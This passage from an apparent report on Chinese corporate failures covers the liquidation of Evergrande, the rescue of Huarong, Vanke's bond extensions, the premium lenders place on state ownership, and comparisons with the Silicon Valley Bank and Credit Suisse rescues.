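Evergrande owned a large stake in Shengjing Bank, in the northeastern city of Shenyang. In September 2021, before the default, it agreed to sell 1.75 billion shares, almost 20 percent of the bank, to a local state-owned company for 9.99 billion yuan. All the money was to go towards repaying Evergrande's debts to Shengjing, so its other creditors would get none of it. The deal protected Shengjing's depositors by improving the bank's loan book and replacing a failing shareholder with a state-backed one.

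The life insurer was also a licensed financial firm, so its regulator had powers that the working group lacked. In 2023 the regulator approved the transfer of the insurer's business to Haigang Life, a new insurer with state-backed shareholders. Policyholders were moved to a successor firm, as Anbang's had been with Dajia. Neither transfer required the state to take over the developer.

Evergrande's other sales went badly. It sold its shares in HengTen Networks, a listed internet company, in several blocks during 2021, at HK$6 a share in June, HK$3.20 in late July and HK$1.28 in November. Some buyers did not pay in full. A subsidiary of Tencent, the technology group, paid about HK$2 billion, but under the agreement that money went to HengTen as a five-year interest-free loan, so Evergrande could not use it to pay creditors. Sellers known to be desperate get poor terms, and a takeover order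 might have given Evergrande more time.

Evergrande Property Services, a listed subsidiary that manages housing estates, was the most valuable business left outside construction. Between December 2020 and August 2021, it pledged 13.4 billion yuan of bank deposits as security for loans to outside companies, which passed most of the money to Evergrande. When the borrowers defaulted, the banks kept the deposits. Evergrande, the main shareholder, had benefited at its subsidiary's expense, as Tomorrow had at Baoshang's on a much larger scale.

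The property manager survived because residents kept paying their fees. It made a profit of 517 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and had almost no interest-bearing debt, according to Yicai Global's *China Evergrande Strikes USD513 Million Deal to Offload Key Profitable Unit* (2026). Evergrande had first tried to sell it in 2021. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that the investment firm PAG would buy about 51 percent for HK$4 billion ($513 million). PAG agreed to pay an average of HK$0.73 a share, almost 40 percent below the market price before the announcement.

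### The Hong Kong liquidation

On 24 June 2022 the creditor Top Shine Global asked a Hong Kong court to wind up the parent company. The court let the case run for 19 months while Evergrande tried to agree on a restructuring with its creditors. On the last Friday before the final hearing, the company again asked for more time. Judge Linda Chan refused and ordered the winding-up on 29 January 2024. She found that Evergrande had no restructuring proposal, "let alone a viable proposal" with enough support, according to the judgment as quoted by barristers at DCC. She added that independent liquidators could better protect the creditors.

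This was the first time anyone had formally removed the parent's management, and it came more than two years after officials arrived at headquarters. A creditor had asked for it in a court outside the mainland legal system. Siu said the company would keep its mainland operations going, according to ThePrint.

At the time of the order, the group reported $240 billion of assets against $329 billion of debts, according to Mingtiandi's *Hong Kong court orders wind up of China Evergrande*. At their reported values, the assets would have covered 73 cents of each dollar owed, but those values were unreliable, and most of the assets belonged to mainland subsidiaries with their own creditors. The liquidators have taken control of more than 100 Evergrande subsidiaries in several jurisdictions, but they consider the chance of recovering assets from the mainland ones "remote", according to AsiaOne's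 *China Evergrande liquidators recover 1% of debt claims* (2026).

By October 2026 the liquidators had recovered $435.9 million against claims of about $46 billion, a little under 1 percent. The claims are more than twice the value of the international bonds, presumably because they include other loans, guarantees and interest. The liquidators had sold aircraft, club memberships and 96 artworks from the Hong Kong headquarters, whose collection included works by Picasso and Monet. The art raised $28.8 million, less than Evergrande had paid for it. The liquidators also wanted an American university to return $2 million of a donation. They hope to make a first payment to creditors in the first half of 2027, but have not said how much it will be.

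The sale of the property manager could raise the total to about 2 percent of claims, before deducting costs and any share that goes to creditors of the subsidiary that owns part of the stake. Lawsuits could bring in much more. The liquidators are seeking $8.4 billion from PwC, which audited Evergrande. If they won and collected all of it, that would cover about 18 percent of claims. PwC has already paid or agreed to pay about $62 million in mainland fines and $166 million in fines and compensation in Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press's *China moves to wrap up saga of troubled property giant Evergrande* (2026).

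The Hong Kong exchange delisted Evergrande on 25 August 2025. Evergrande's shares are almost certainly worthless, because shareholders rank behind creditors who can expect to recover very little.

### The verdicts and the mainland liquidation

Hui pleaded guilty in April 2026. On 20 August a Shenzhen court sentenced him to life in prison and ordered the confiscation of all his personal property. It found him and the parent company guilty of illegally taking deposits from the public, fundraising fraud, illegal lending, securities fraud, disclosure violations and bribery. It fined the parent 8.82 billion yuan and Evergrande Real Estate, the main mainland company, 7 billion. Another 56 people, including two of Hui's sons, received sentences of between 22 months and 18 years, according to Business Standard's *Evergrande founder Hui Ka Yan gets life term, firms fined $2.4 bn* (2026). Anbang's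 founder, Wu Xiaohui, also received an 18-year sentence.

The fines can hardly hurt the people who ran the companies, since both companies are insolvent. They will also make little difference to creditors. Even if the mainland company's fine ranked equally with its other debts, it would increase those debts by less than half a percent.

The confiscation may matter more. Hui's worldwide assets total about $7.7 billion, and a Hong Kong judge had already barred him from disposing of them because the liquidators there want them for the parent company's creditors. Jonathan Leitch, a restructuring lawyer quoted by the Associated Press, says it is unclear whether others will now make competing claims on the same assets.

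On 21 August, the day after the verdict, the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court accepted a bankruptcy petition against Evergrande Real Estate. A branch of Guangzhou Rural Commercial Bank had filed it on the grounds that the company could not pay its debts and had too few assets to cover them, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court accepts Evergrande's liquidation case* (2026). Both problems had been obvious for years, and mainland courts had already accepted cases against smaller parts of the group, including its Guangdong subsidiary in August 2025. The timing suggests that the authorities wanted to settle the criminal case before dealing with the main company. Foreky Wong, a restructuring specialist, thinks they "may already have a road map".

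The court appointed a "liquidation group" to administer the company, whose debts Caixin puts at nearly 2 trillion yuan. Chinese bankruptcy law allows such a group to include government officials, so the state can keep some influence over what the administrators sell and to whom. Creditors had until 21 November to submit claims. The administrators must then check the claims and hold a creditors' meeting, and the court can declare the company bankrupt after an audit.

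Wong expects creditors to recover a single-digit percentage of what Evergrande owes them. No public fund is offering to buy their claims, as one did for Baoshang's large creditors. Industry experts think the liquidation could take more than a decade.

### Did going slowly work?

Evergrande did not cause a sudden financial crash. American stocks fell by a little more than 2.5 percent over two trading days in September 2021, when investors were also worried about US interest rates. In November 2021 Ong and colleagues judged that the damage was fairly well contained but that the risk of contagion remained significant. Over the following years, the damage to banks stayed fairly well contained, but contagion did reach other developers and home owners.

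The gradual approach deserves some of the credit. At the end of 2021 Evergrande had 1,241 projects on sale and enough land to build 260 million square metres. If a court had ordered a quick liquidation, administrators would have had to sell much of this into a falling market, while construction stopped at hundreds of sites. Other developers had borrowed against similar land, so lower prices would have reduced the value of their collateral too. Chinese banks had lent 23.5 trillion yuan to the property industry, and a 1 percent loss on those loans would have exceeded the shortfall at Baoshang.

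Evergrande was less dangerous to the financial system than its size suggested. It owed only about a third of its debt to financial institutions. Most of its banks had lent it a small share of their assets, usually against land or other collateral, and foreign banks had lent it little directly. Baoshang, which owed a fifth as much, upset the interbank market within days because its creditors were the institutions that lend to one another there. The calm after Evergrande's default is therefore weaker evidence for going slowly than it seems.

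But critics of the delay can point to the damage outside the banks. Home prices have fallen by roughly 20 percent or more since 2021, and many other developers have failed. Unpaid suppliers had their own workers and creditors to pay. Half-built towers gave people reason to avoid presales from any private developer, even a financially sound one. That cut off the money the industry used for construction and left more towers half-built. At the end of 2022, a year after the working group arrived, Evergrande still owed home buyers about three quarters as much as it had at the start.

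The dates weaken part of this argument. Fantasia, Sinic and Modern Land, three smaller developers, had all missed bond payments by the end of October 2021, before Guangdong sent anyone to Evergrande. Kaisa defaulted within days of the working group's arrival. The slow handling of Evergrande can't have caused these failures. The borrowing limits and falling sales are much better explanations, and Beijing was willing to accept some of the economic damage. A Peking University economist told the Associated Press in December 2021 that the government cared more about changing the structure of the economy than about growth. A weaker economy and an excess of housing in many smaller cities have also held prices down.

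The delay was probably harmful in some areas and harmless in others. Offshore bondholders lost a great deal by waiting, but settling with them faster would have done little for Chinese home prices. Leaving Hui in charge until 2023 had no obvious benefit. Nor did publishing the accounts late, which hid the size of the shortfall from prospective homebuyers and suppliers. Finishing homes sooner would have helped most, because it would have reassured the buyers on whom every other developer depended.

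The state could have moved Evergrande's building sites into a successor firm in 2021, as it had done with Anbang's assets, but this would have required a great deal of public money. By then, home buyers had paid 974 billion yuan for homes they had not received, almost six times the public funds used at Baoshang. Finishing those homes may have cost less, but the state would have had to find the money before it knew how many other developers would need the same help.

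## China Huarong and Vanke: failing firms with state owners

Anbang, Baoshang and Evergrande had private owners, who lost everything or nearly everything. China Huarong Asset Management and the developer China Vanke had state shareholders when they got into trouble. The Ministry of Finance controlled Huarong, and in 2021 other state-owned groups agreed to recapitalise it while it kept paying its bonds. Vanke's largest shareholder is Shenzhen Metro Group, owned by the city of Shenzhen. Shenzhen Metro's loans helped Vanke repay bonds in full for most of 2025, but later covered only partial payments.

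### Huarong under Lai Xiaomin

Huarong is one of four companies that the central government set up in 1999 to take bad loans off the big state banks. It was supposed to buy overdue debts cheaply and collect what it could. Under Lai Xiaomin, its chairman and Party secretary, it added a bank, a brokerage, a trust company and a leasing business. Its assets grew sixfold, from 309 billion yuan in late 2012 to 1.87 trillion at the end of 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Cover Story* (2021). It also sold more than $20 billion of bonds outside the mainland to pay for deals abroad.

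Lai fell from power in April 2018. A court convicted him of embezzlement, bigamy and taking 1.79 billion yuan in bribes over ten years, and sentenced him to death. He was executed in January 2021. None of the private owners in the earlier cases received a death sentence. Lai's punishment probably had more to do with his crime than with the damage he caused, since he was a state official who took bribes in return for decisions.

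Huarong still reported small profits for 2018 and 2019, after Lai had gone, and then missed the March 2021 deadline for its 2020 results. The results it published on 29 August showed a loss of 106.3 billion yuan, of which 102.9 billion was attributable to its shareholders (China Huarong, 2021). Shareholders' equity fell from 121.3 billion yuan to 18.2 billion over the year, and the ratio of assets to that equity rose from 14 to 90.

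Its auditor, Ernst & Young, approved the balance sheet but gave no opinion on the profit and loss account, possibly because it could not tell how much of the loss belonged to earlier years. The company blamed Lai's "aggressive operation and disorderly expansion", which leaves out the role of the Ministry of Finance. The ministry owned 61 percent of Huarong in 2020 and could have asked questions as majority shareholder, but state ownership did no better than private ownership at stopping a powerful chairman.

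### The bond panic and the CITIC rescue

The missed deadline upset markets across Asia. Huarong had $242 billion of liabilities, including about $21 billion of offshore bonds, according to Caixin Global's *China Huarong Set to Divulge Full Damage After Roiling Markets* (2021). The Hong Kong exchange suspended trading in Huarong's shares on 1 April, and the bonds plunged. Like Baoshang, Huarong depended on lenders who could quickly withdraw their funding. In June 2021, 578 billion of its 782 billion yuan of borrowings was due within a year.

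In early April an official at the CBIRC said that Huarong was operating normally and had "ample liquidity". The bonds recovered somewhat but remained volatile for months because the official had promised no money. On 18 August Huarong announced that CITIC Group, the largest state-owned financial conglomerate, would lead a group of five investors. CITIC planned to invest between 20 and 50 billion yuan and replace the ministry as the largest shareholder. BloombergQuint's *Huarong Posts $15.9 Billion Loss in 2020, Flags Asset Sales* reported that sources expected $7.7 billion of new capital in total, or about 50 billion yuan, which is slightly more than CITIC's profit for 2020.

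The state was therefore paying for the rescue mostly with its own companies' money, as it had when ICBC bought into Bank of Jinzhou. CITIC also had a commercial reason to take part, because it had no national licence to deal in bad debts.

Huarong paid its bondholders on time during the panic. It said it had repaid 94 bonds, worth 63.3 billion yuan, between 1 April and 18 August. Most were probably domestic, since Huarong's offshore debt fell by only about $2 billion (13 billion yuan) over roughly the same period, although Caixin Global calls them all offshore bonds. Nearly $20 billion of offshore bonds remained outstanding in late August, and the company said it had no plan to restructure its debts. Investors who sold during the panic took losses. Shareholders did worse, losing 85 percent of their equity before the new investors diluted their stakes.

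Ownership is only one possible reason why Huarong's lenders did better than Baoshang's. Huarong was also three times as large, and on its audited accounts it was still solvent, with total equity of 64 billion yuan, whereas Baoshang had a shortfall of 220 billion. But Ernst & Young had classed about 380 billion yuan of Huarong's assets as risky, and a further loss of 17 percent on those would have used up the equity.

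Huarong didn't need a takeover order because state ownership already gave the government the power to replace the chairman and choose the new investors. The regulator could have issued an order, since Huarong was a financial firm.

### Vanke: from full repayment to instalments

Vanke was once China's largest homebuilder and a model of mixed ownership, in which a state shareholder left the business to professional managers. This arrangement ended in stages after heavy losses. In January 2025 Xin Jie, the chairman of Shenzhen Metro, also became Vanke's chairman, and his predecessor, Yu Liang, stepped down to executive vice president. Vanke changed its chairman again that October. Caixin reported that Huang Yu, an official from a local financial regulator, became president in July 2026. All six nominees for the non-independent seats on the next board came from Shenzhen's government or its companies,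 according to China Economic Review's *China Vanke looks to state control in board overhaul as losses mount* (2026). Shenzhen could install its own managers at Vanke, whereas Guangdong had needed a working group to direct Evergrande's.

By June 2025, Shenzhen Metro had also made Vanke five loans that year, and Vanke had repaid nearly 15 billion yuan of public debt on time. The loans run for up to three years, and Vanke can extend them if Shenzhen Metro agrees. Caixin's *深圳地铁年初至今新增借款45亿元 供万科展期* (2026) gives the interest rate as 2.34 percent, cut to 2.29 percent in June 2026. No private lender would offer that rate to a company in Vanke's condition, so the loans contain a large subsidy. They replace Vanke's debt to bondholders with debt to the city, so they don't reduce what it owes.

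In late November 2025 Vanke began asking bondholders to accept later repayment, starting with a 2 billion yuan note due on 15 December. It first proposed delaying the whole repayment by a year. According to Yicai, the holders bargained and accepted 40 percent of the principal up front, plus a fixed 100,000 yuan per account, with the rest delayed by a year. Vanke had extended ten bonds by July 2026. Shenzhen Metro lent it 4.5 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, largely to fund the upfront payments.

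The rest of the December note is now due, and Vanke wants a second extension. The table tracks an investor's 100 yuan holding of the original note, excluding the small fixed payment.

| Date | Principal repaid | Interest paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026, under the first extension | 40 | |
| 15 December 2026, as proposed | 3 | 1.80 |
| 15 December 2029, as proposed | 57 | 5.13 |

An investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year for lending to a company like Vanke would value the last payment at about 47 yuan in December 2026, 10 yuan less than the principal owed. The delay amounts to a haircut that does not appear in the accounts, and it would grow with a third extension.

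Vanke is securing the note with money that three project companies owe it, none of which it had collected by 3 December 2026. It also promises not to repay a larger share of the principal on bonds originally due later than on this note. Holders are due to vote on 8 December, and the plan needs more than 90 percent of the votes. A separate proposal would give Vanke until 27 January 2027 before a missed payment counts as a default.

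The offer of 5 percent instead of 40 shows how much the company has weakened. Vanke lost 88.6 billion yuan in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost another 8.99 billion, and sales fell 48.3 percent from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Chinese homebuilder Vanke seeks bond delay again as distress deepens* (2026). Caixin reported that Vanke held 52.45 billion yuan in cash at the end of September against nearly 190 billion of short-term debt. The cash covers about 28 percent of that debt, less than the 36 percent that Evergrande reported six months before it defaulted. Shenzhen Metro's 4.5 billion yuan is little more than 2 percent of Vanke's short-term debt.

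Vanke owed 351 billion yuan in June 2026, about 72 percent of it to banks. In September, financial regulators asked some of these banks not to classify overdue Vanke loans as bad, to extend repayment deadlines and in some cases to collect interest later, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *PROPERTY REVIEW* (2026). Vanke was therefore already behind on payments to some banks, although it had avoided a formal default. The regulators' request costs the government nothing immediately, but it makes the banks' published accounts less reliable. Inspectors in Inner Mongolia had done the same to Baoshang's accounts, though there is no sign of bribery this time.

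### How Zhuhai treats a company it owns outright

Zhuhai, a much smaller city nearby, has gone further than Shenzhen with a third company, Zhuhai Huafa Group, which builds homes and runs infrastructure and financial businesses for the city. In late 2026 the group failed to repay two trust products and asked banks for more time, according to The Business Times' *China’s Huafa gains ‘full support’ of local government amid bond selloff* (2026).

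The city promised its "full support". *珠海1000亿驰援华发* (米宅, 2026), a self-published property column, reports that the city had already provided more than 40 billion yuan and planned to mobilise nearly 70 billion more. The total would equal about a fifth of Huafa's liabilities. Caixin reports that some of this help comes from other city-owned companies buying Huafa's assets. Such sales raise cash for Huafa only as long as the buyers have some, and they spread its problems to healthier firms. Zhuhai had asked the provincial government for help in September, so its own resources may not be enough.

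Shenzhen is richer, so a lack of money can't easily explain why it has done less. The size of the stake probably matters more. Zhuhai's state-asset office owns 93.48 percent of Huafa, while Shenzhen Metro is only Vanke's largest shareholder, and a full rescue of Vanke would benefit all the others. Huafa's failure would also damage Zhuhai's credit. The rating agency China Lianhe kept Huafa at AAA, the top grade, in November 2026, even though the company had lost 7.7 billion yuan before tax in nine months. The agency noted that repayment would depend more on outside support, so the grade reflects Zhuhai's backing more than Huafa's finances.

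At both companies, publicly traded bonds have been treated better than other debts. Huafa kept paying its bonds while it missed payments on trust products, and Shenzhen Metro lends mainly to cover Vanke's bonds while banks wait to be repaid. A bond default becomes public immediately and raises borrowing costs for other firms with the same owner. Even without a bond default, the two companies' troubles have led savers to withdraw money from wealth-management products and made borrowing harder for weaker companies, according to Wang (2026), in *China's Wealth Products Face Redemption Pressure as Developer Debt Fears Mount*.

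### What lenders charge for the lack of a state owner

A handful of cases can't separate the effect of state ownership from the other differences between these firms, but bond prices come closer. In *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Geng and Pan (2023) studied the bonds of 401 state-owned and 365 other listed companies, excluding financial firms, from January 2010 to June 2020. They calculated each bond's credit spread, which is its extra yield over a bond of the same maturity from the state-owned China Development Bank. They compared the spreads of state-owned and other companies, allowing for differences in credit rating, company size, industry, maturity and how easily the bonds traded. The remaining gap is the premium that investors placed on state ownership.

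| Period | Listed companies (percentage points) | Unlisted companies (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2014 to March 2018 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| April 2018 to June 2020 | 1.13 | 1.81 |

Before April 2018, a listed private company with 1 billion yuan of bonds paid about 2.7 million yuan a year more than a similar state-owned one. That month regulators restricted the asset managers who bought many of these bonds, and the difference afterwards was about 11.3 million yuan a year. The gap in borrowing costs for listed companies jumped from 0.28 to 0.98 percentage points within a quarter and peaked at 1.54 points in the third quarter of 2019.

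Geng and Pan think the state's willingness to help stayed the same while the help became more valuable. When buyers are scarce, a company must sell new bonds at a low price to replace its maturing ones, and at some point its owners would rather let it fail than cover the cost. A possible bailout postpones that point. In a calm market, the possibility of a bailout hardly matters because almost every company can refinance.

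Geng and Pan tested this with two measures of how close each company was to default. A standard measure, based on the company's assets, debts and volatility, explained none of the gap and rated private companies as healthier on average. Their own measure adds the government's shareholding and the state of the market, and it reduced the gap after April 2018 from 1.13 percentage points to 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap itself doesn't depend on their model, but this explanation of it is less conclusive than it looks. The measure includes government ownership, so it was likely to absorb some of a gap between state-owned and private firms, and Geng and Pan assumed that the market shock was twice its earlier strength.

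Among the listed companies in the sample, 28 private ones (7.7 percent) and two state-owned ones (0.5 percent) defaulted. These counts are not adjusted for differences in size, but investors were evidently right to expect state-owned companies to fail less often.

Their caution also hurt companies that were not at fault. Before 2018, private companies earned a quarterly return on assets about 0.55 percentage points higher than state-owned ones. That advantage then disappeared, and Geng and Pan attribute part of the decline to the loss of credit.

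### When the state let its own companies default

Beijing has sometimes let state-owned companies default, even those owned by the central government. In April 2015 Baoding Tianwei, a power-equipment maker whose parent was a large centrally owned group, became the first state-owned company to miss a payment on a mainland bond. Sinosteel, also centrally owned, followed in October. Zhang's *Rolling back "too big to fail"* reports that bonds of state-owned companies fell by 1.53 percent relative to others in the 60-day window around the Tianwei default.

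State-owned companies also cut investment after the default, by an average of 2.4 percent of assets relative to similar private companies, according to *The Real Effects of Implicit Government Guarantee* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2023). Buyers of state-owned companies' new bonds demanded stronger protection. Some of the lost investment was probably wasteful, since poorly managed companies cut the most and stock markets responded better to state-owned companies' later acquisitions. But the cuts were concentrated among companies short of finance. Investment hardly changed at companies that borrowed from large state banks, so they still had support despite the bond default.

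This seems to conflict with Geng and Pan, who find no drop in the premium after 2014. Both findings can be true because the premium compares state-owned companies with private ones, and private companies had begun to default too. Investors could lose some faith in the state and still trust private borrowers less than state-owned ones.

In 2020, a bond default by Yongcheng, a coal company owned by Henan province, led investors to distinguish between financially weak and strong state-owned companies. Li and Zhang find that spreads for the weak companies then rose by half a percentage point relative to those for the strong ones. Li and Zhang connect this with Beijing's efforts to reduce guarantees from local governments.

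### What state ownership buys

State ownership mainly gives a failing firm time and cheap refinancing. Vanke borrowed at below 2.5 percent and, by late 2026, had survived for a year after it stopped repaying its bonds in full. A private developer with the same accounts would probably have defaulted. Ownership also lets the state replace managers without legal proceedings. It doesn't guarantee full repayment, and it didn't protect Lai or Huarong's other shareholders.

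Size can't explain these advantages. Geng and Pan control for size and still find a premium, and Evergrande owed far more than Huarong and is now in liquidation. Size does affect the form of help once officials decide to step in, because few companies other than CITIC could have absorbed Huarong's losses. State ownership isn't necessary for a rescue either. Bank of Jinzhou's creditors were repaid in full because officials feared for other small banks, and the state became the bank's main owner only during the rescue.

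Central backing is stronger than local backing mainly because Beijing has more money, controls the largest state-owned groups and can direct the banks. But it doesn't always use this power. It rescued Huarong, which had borrowed from lenders at home and abroad whose panic could spread, but let Tianwei and Sinosteel default, since they were industrial companies whose defaults the financial system could absorb. A city is more likely to run out of money, and it has to ask the province or Beijing when it needs the banks to cooperate. Vanke's lenders have had help from both levels of government, but the city's loans are small relative to Vanke's debts, and regulators have so far only allowed lenders to wait longer for repayment.

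## What the Chinese cases share, and how Western rescues differ

The cases of Anbang, Baoshang, Bank of Jinzhou, Evergrande and Huarong are far enough along to compare, but Vanke's is not, because its bondholders are still voting on payment extensions. The table measures time from when the authorities first acted to rescue or steer the firm, or moved against the person who controlled it.

| | Anbang | Baoshang | Jinzhou | Evergrande | Huarong |
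| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Short-term policies funding assets that were slow to sell; fake capital | Main shareholder drained the bank | Lenders fled after Baoshang; hidden bad loans | Borrowing limits, falling sales, no cash | Losses from a corrupt expansion; late accounts |
| Form of control | Takeover order, then 98% state ownership | Takeover order, with a state bank as custodian | State investors bought shares | Working group | Existing state ownership |
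| Paid in full | Policyholders, though many had to wait | Households, nearly all companies, smaller interbank lenders | All creditors | No large group; home buyers had priority | Bondholders |
| Who lost | Private shareholders | Large interbank lenders, tier-two bondholders, shareholders | Shareholders, through dilution | Offshore bondholders, suppliers, shareholders, many home buyers | Shareholders, including the Ministry of Finance |
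| Punishment | Founder: 18 years | Controlling owner: 13 years | New president | Founder: life; 56 others sentenced | Chairman executed |
| Successor firm | Dajia | Mengshang; Huishang for four branches | ICBC | None for the developer; Haigang Life for its insurer | None |
| Years to closure | 3, to the liquidation notice | 4½, or 2 from the takeover | 6, to approval of the merger | 5, still open | Never closed |

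Baoshang is the clearest example of a common sequence. The authorities detained the man who controlled the bank, and its branches stayed open after the takeover. A state fund bought most of the large creditors' claims, which made the state the main creditor. The fund also became part owner of both banks that took the usable business. A court liquidated the shell last, when it held almost nothing. Anbang went through the same steps, except that the state became the owner rather than the main creditor and no saver lost money.

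The other three cases fit the sequence less well. Jinzhou had no dominant owner to remove. State investors bought into it, and ICBC received approval to absorb the whole bank six years later, so there was no shell to liquidate. Huarong's chairman lost his post more than three years before the rescue, and the company itself survived. Evergrande fits the sequence least. Its founder stayed on as chairman for more than a year and a half after the working group arrived, and the state did not buy the company or take over its debts. State-backed owners took over only its financial businesses, and the rest went to liquidators.

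The full sequence fits two of the five cases, both privately controlled financial firms under a takeover order. The order probably explains the fit, because it gave officials control of the assets and let them move the good ones before any court became involved. Officials had no such power at Evergrande, where nearly everything went to the courts.

Shareholders lost money in all five cases, even where the main shareholder was the Ministry of Finance. In the four cases where many households had money at stake, officials kept the service running or put those households ahead of other creditors.

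The table leaves out the rescues that drew little news coverage, which are far more numerous. Hundreds of small rural banks have merged into stronger ones since 2025, usually with every debt and deposit intact, and nobody outside the government knows how many were insolvent. Creditors lost money in two of the table's five cases, but in none of the six bank rescues that followed Baoshang. Cases become famous partly because somebody lost money or went to prison, so both outcomes are overrepresented among them. The table also leaves out any firm that officials corrected early enough to prevent a failure.

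### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion of assets before it failed in March 2023. Stempel (2026), in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, writes that the bank had tried to raise its profits by investing heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The bank's portfolio lost at least $4.52 billion. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

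Regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and winds up failed banks, took control. That Sunday, Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that all depositors, insured or not, would have access to their money the next morning. American law normally requires the FDIC to choose the resolution that costs its fund least. To make an exception, the Treasury secretary needed recommendations from the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and had to consult the President.

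The statement, as copied on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also excluded shareholders and certain unsecured lenders from help. The agencies promised that taxpayers would bear no losses, because other banks would cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors through a special levy. Anbang's rescue fund works in a similar way.

The FDIC moved the bank's business into a temporary bridge bank, which Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2023) identifies as Silicon Valley Bank, N.A. On 26 March, 16 days after the closure, First Citizens of North Carolina agreed to take over all the deposits and loans. It bought about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, paying 77 cents on the dollar.

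The government kept much of the risk. The FDIC retained about $90 billion of securities and other assets and agreed to share losses on the commercial loans. In return, it received a right to profit by up to $500 million from any rise in First Citizens' share price, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank*. The FDIC expected the deposit insurance fund to lose about $20 billion.

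Baoshang's first weekend had followed the same timetable four years earlier, but its successor bank took 11 months to open. Differences in the two banks' assets explain much of this gap. A buyer can look up the price of a government bond, but Baoshang's takeover team had to trace loans to shell companies before anyone could value the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank's losses were also smaller in proportion to its assets. A smaller proportional loss makes it much easier to promise everyone full payment. The bank had $167 billion in assets on 10 March (Fortune 2023), so the expected loss of $20 billion was about 12 percent of them. Baoshang's shortfall was 40 percent of the assets it claimed to have.

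The American guarantee was more generous than the Chinese one in one respect. It covered Silicon Valley Bank deposits of any size, whereas most kinds of large claim on Baoshang were fully protected only up to a limit. Liu and colleagues point out that neither bank was systemically important. They think fully rescuing a small bank can be rational in both countries, because it may cost far less than dealing with several failures after lenders lose confidence.

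The guarantee of all deposits did not protect the bank's former parent company, which had $1.71 billion on deposit there. The trust that succeeded the parent sued the FDIC for the money, but on 28 August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose let the FDIC keep it. She found that officers of the parent had mismanaged the bank's investments and approved a $294 million dividend shortly before the failure, according to ArentFox Schiff, the law firm that represented the FDIC. The damage they had done exceeded the deposit, so it cancelled the claim.

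### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large international banks, and its customers were leaving in March 2023 after years of losses and scandals. On 19 March, officials announced that its rival UBS would buy it with extraordinary state support, rather than the Swiss state taking it over. UBS paid 3 billion francs, which some thought cheap, according to the Family Wealth Report.

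On the same day, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Like the tier-two bonds that Baoshang wrote off in 2020, AT1 bonds count towards a bank's capital, and the bank can cancel them when an event defined in the contract occurs. The write-off reduced the debt of the bank UBS was acquiring and increased its equity by the same amount.

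Shareholders usually lose everything before lenders lose anything. In the Credit Suisse rescue, shareholders received 3 billion francs while the AT1 bondholders received nothing. About 3,000 of the bondholders appealed. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in a test case that the write-off was unlawful and revoked FINMA's order.

The court's reasoning, published two weeks later, started with the contract. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that the event that would have allowed a write-off had not occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements that weekend. It was short of cash, which the state's support had provided without directly adding to its capital.

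FINMA also relied on legislation, so the court had to decide whether the law allowed the write-off even though the contract did not. It found the existing banking law too vague to justify taking property on this scale. The government had added an explicit power to its emergency ordinance on the day of the write-off, but the court found this unconstitutional in several respects.

FINMA (2025) responded that the write-down was part of a package to stabilise the bank, and that the merger had needed extraordinary state support. UBS also appealed, arguing that investors must be able to rely on AT1 bonds to absorb losses in a crisis, according to finews.asia's *UBS to Appeal Court Ruling on Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. This argument can also weaken UBS's case, because investors need to trust that a bank will cancel such bonds only under the agreed conditions.

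The bonds remain at zero because the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling's effect during the appeal (Lindemann, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, 2026). The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, had already put the other AT1 cases on hold (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending as of 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

Even a final victory for the bondholders would not settle whether they recover their money, since the lower court has not decided whether to reverse the write-off. If the bonds were restored in full, UBS would presumably owe the debt, which is more than five times the price it paid for the bank. The state could also face claims for compensation.

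The Federal Supreme Court has sided with the government in two related cases. In October 2025 it rejected a former shareholder's claim for damages. In its written reasons, published in September 2026, it accepted that the situation justified emergency powers, although the reasons leave some questions open, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In October 2026 the court upheld the cancellation of bonuses and criticised the Federal Administrative Court, which had ruled the other way, for reading the law too narrowly. That criticism is a concern for the bondholders, because the same lower court decided their case. But unlike the bonus case, theirs also depends on whether the contract's trigger had occurred.

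If the lower court is right, Chinese regulators treated Baoshang's bondholders more correctly than the Swiss treated Credit Suisse's, because at Baoshang the trigger in the contract had occurred and the shareholders had already lost everything. It is unclear whether a Chinese court would have given the bondholders a serious hearing.

### How far the contrast holds

Both China and Western governments have taken control of failing firms, and China does not protect all creditors from losses. It made Baoshang's large lenders take losses, and Evergrande's creditors will probably recover very little. Some of the firms Western governments took over were much larger than Baoshang.

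In September 2008 the US Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received the right to 79.9 percent of the company. The government replaced the chief executive and paid AIG's trading partners in full. That month the authorities also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American mortgages. They used conservatorship, in which the regulator assumes the powers of the board and shareholders. Conservatorship closely resembles a Chinese takeover order but has no two-year limit.

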